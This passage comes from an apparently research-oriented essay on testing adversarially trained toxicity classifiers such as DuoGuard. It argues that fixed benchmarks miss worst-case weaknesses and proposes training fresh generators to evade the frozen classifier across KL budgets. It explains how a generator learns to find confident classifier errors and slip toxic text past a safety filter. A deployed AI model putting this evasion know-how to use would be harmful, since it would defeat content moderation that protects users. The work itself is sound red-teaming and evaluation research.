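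ToxiGAN trains its generators against a discriminator that sorts texts into different kinds of hate speech, neutral text and fakes, not against the toxicity classifier that Li and colleagues finally evaluate. A generator succeeds when the discriminator classifies its text as a genuine example of the intended kind, whereas DuoGuard's generator succeeds when the classifier mislabels its text. ToxiGAN's results therefore support adversarial training as a way of generating realistic examples, but they don't show whether a classifier learns more from its own errors.

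Ilin and colleagues' loop would allow a cleaner test of that question. Their generator writes 10,000 prompts after imitating hard examples and another 10,000 after reinforcement learning. Training two copies of the same classifier, one on each batch, would keep the amount of new text equal. A third batch, from a generator that had imitated randomly chosen examples, would show the effect of choosing hard ones. Label errors could still confound the comparison, since they also raise the generator's reward.

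### Why a benchmark can't test the minimax claim

Even with all these controls, a fixed benchmark would only measure how well a classifier does on texts collected beforehand. The minimax claim concerns the worst that a generator can do after seeing the classifier. Two classifiers with identical F1 scores can differ greatly in how well they hold up against such a generator.

For example, a benchmark for the three-text game could contain 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, the proportions that the reference generator produces, with one third of the Bs labelled toxic. The equilibrium classifier for β = 1 scores B at 0.41, and a second classifier scores it at 0.01. Both score A at almost 1 and C at almost 0. At a threshold of 0.5, both flag only A, so they have the same precision (100%), recall (80%) and F1 (89%).

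The two classifiers were indistinguishable on the benchmark. A new generator was trained against each of them, with β = 1. Its payoff reached 0.25 against the equilibrium classifier and 1.52 against the other. The second payoff was higher because the generator turned 96% of toxic seeds into B, and the classifier gave each of those texts a 99% probability of being benign.

Log loss on the benchmark would show some of the difference, since it penalises the second classifier's confidence on the toxic Bs. But it would still weight those texts by how often they occur in the benchmark. If B made up one text in a thousand instead of three in ten, the problem would have little effect on the average loss, even though a generator could still make B common.

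Deng and colleagues have evidence that DuoGuard's first classifier had this weakness. They plotted the probabilities it assigned to the texts it got wrong in four French datasets. Most of the toxic texts it missed had scores near 0, and most of the benign texts it flagged had scores near 1. Log loss rewards a generator for finding such confident errors. The paper doesn't include a matching plot for the finished classifier, which would have shown whether two rounds of training made its errors less confident.

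Fixed benchmarks can also miss a benefit of adversarial training. Dinan and colleagues' repaired classifier did far better than its matched control on messages written to fool a classifier, even though its precision on ordinary Wikipedia comments had fallen. If DuoGuard's game produced similar robustness, standard benchmarks might show little of it. A classifier trained on a random sample of synthetic text could then match DuoGuard's F1 and still be much easier to evade.

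### Training a new generator against the finished classifier

A direct test would train a new generator against the frozen classifier, as Oliehoek and colleagues did with their networks on artificial data. For DuoGuard, the new generator would start from the reference model and rewrite seeds that neither player had used in training. It should learn from texts it writes during the attack, as in Ilin and colleagues' loop, because pairs collected beforehand would cover only weaknesses the old generator had already found.

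The experiments would measure the classifier's log loss and error rate at several values of the adversarial generator's KL divergence from the reference generator, with small values representing mild rewording and large ones determined evasion. Readers could also compare the measured log loss with the theoretical bound, which grows with the divergence.

Measuring an attack also avoids estimating the worst payoff from the reference generator's samples, which is unreliable at a β of 0.01. A trained generator can write the rare texts that matter often enough for them to be studied. The KL penalty must still be subtracted from its payoff, which is possible because both language models give a probability for each text the new generator writes.

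A weak attack would make the classifier look safer than it is. Suppose the new generator in the example above learned to turn only 30% of toxic seeds into B, up from 20%. Its payoff against the overconfident classifier would be 0.68, less than half the true maximum of 1.52. Any attack's payoff is therefore a lower limit on what the best generator could achieve. Researchers can raise that limit by training several generators with different settings and reporting the most successful one.

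People would also have to read a sample of the texts that got through, because training rewards the new generator, as it did the old one, for changing whether a text is actually toxic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rewrites of toxic seeds get past the classifier, and readers judge 100 of the 300 to be harmless. If the 700 texts it caught are all toxic, the classifier missed 200 of 900 toxic texts, or 22%, rather than the 30% calculated from the seeds' labels.

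Interpreting the error rate after such an attack requires running the same attack, with the same amount of computing, on the classifier trained only on seeds and the one trained on a random sample of synthetic text. If DuoGuard's loss rose less than the random-sample classifier's at the same divergence, this would be evidence that learning from adversarial texts made DuoGuard harder to exploit. An attack with a generator built from a different language model could test whether the protection extends beyond the style of DuoGuard's own generator.

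Testing whether the two players had reached an equilibrium would also require training a new classifier against the final generator. The three-text game shows why both tests are needed. When the reference generator faces the classifier that is best against it, no new classifier can lower the payoff below 0.19, but a new generator can raise it to 0.26 at β = 1, so the pair is not at equilibrium.
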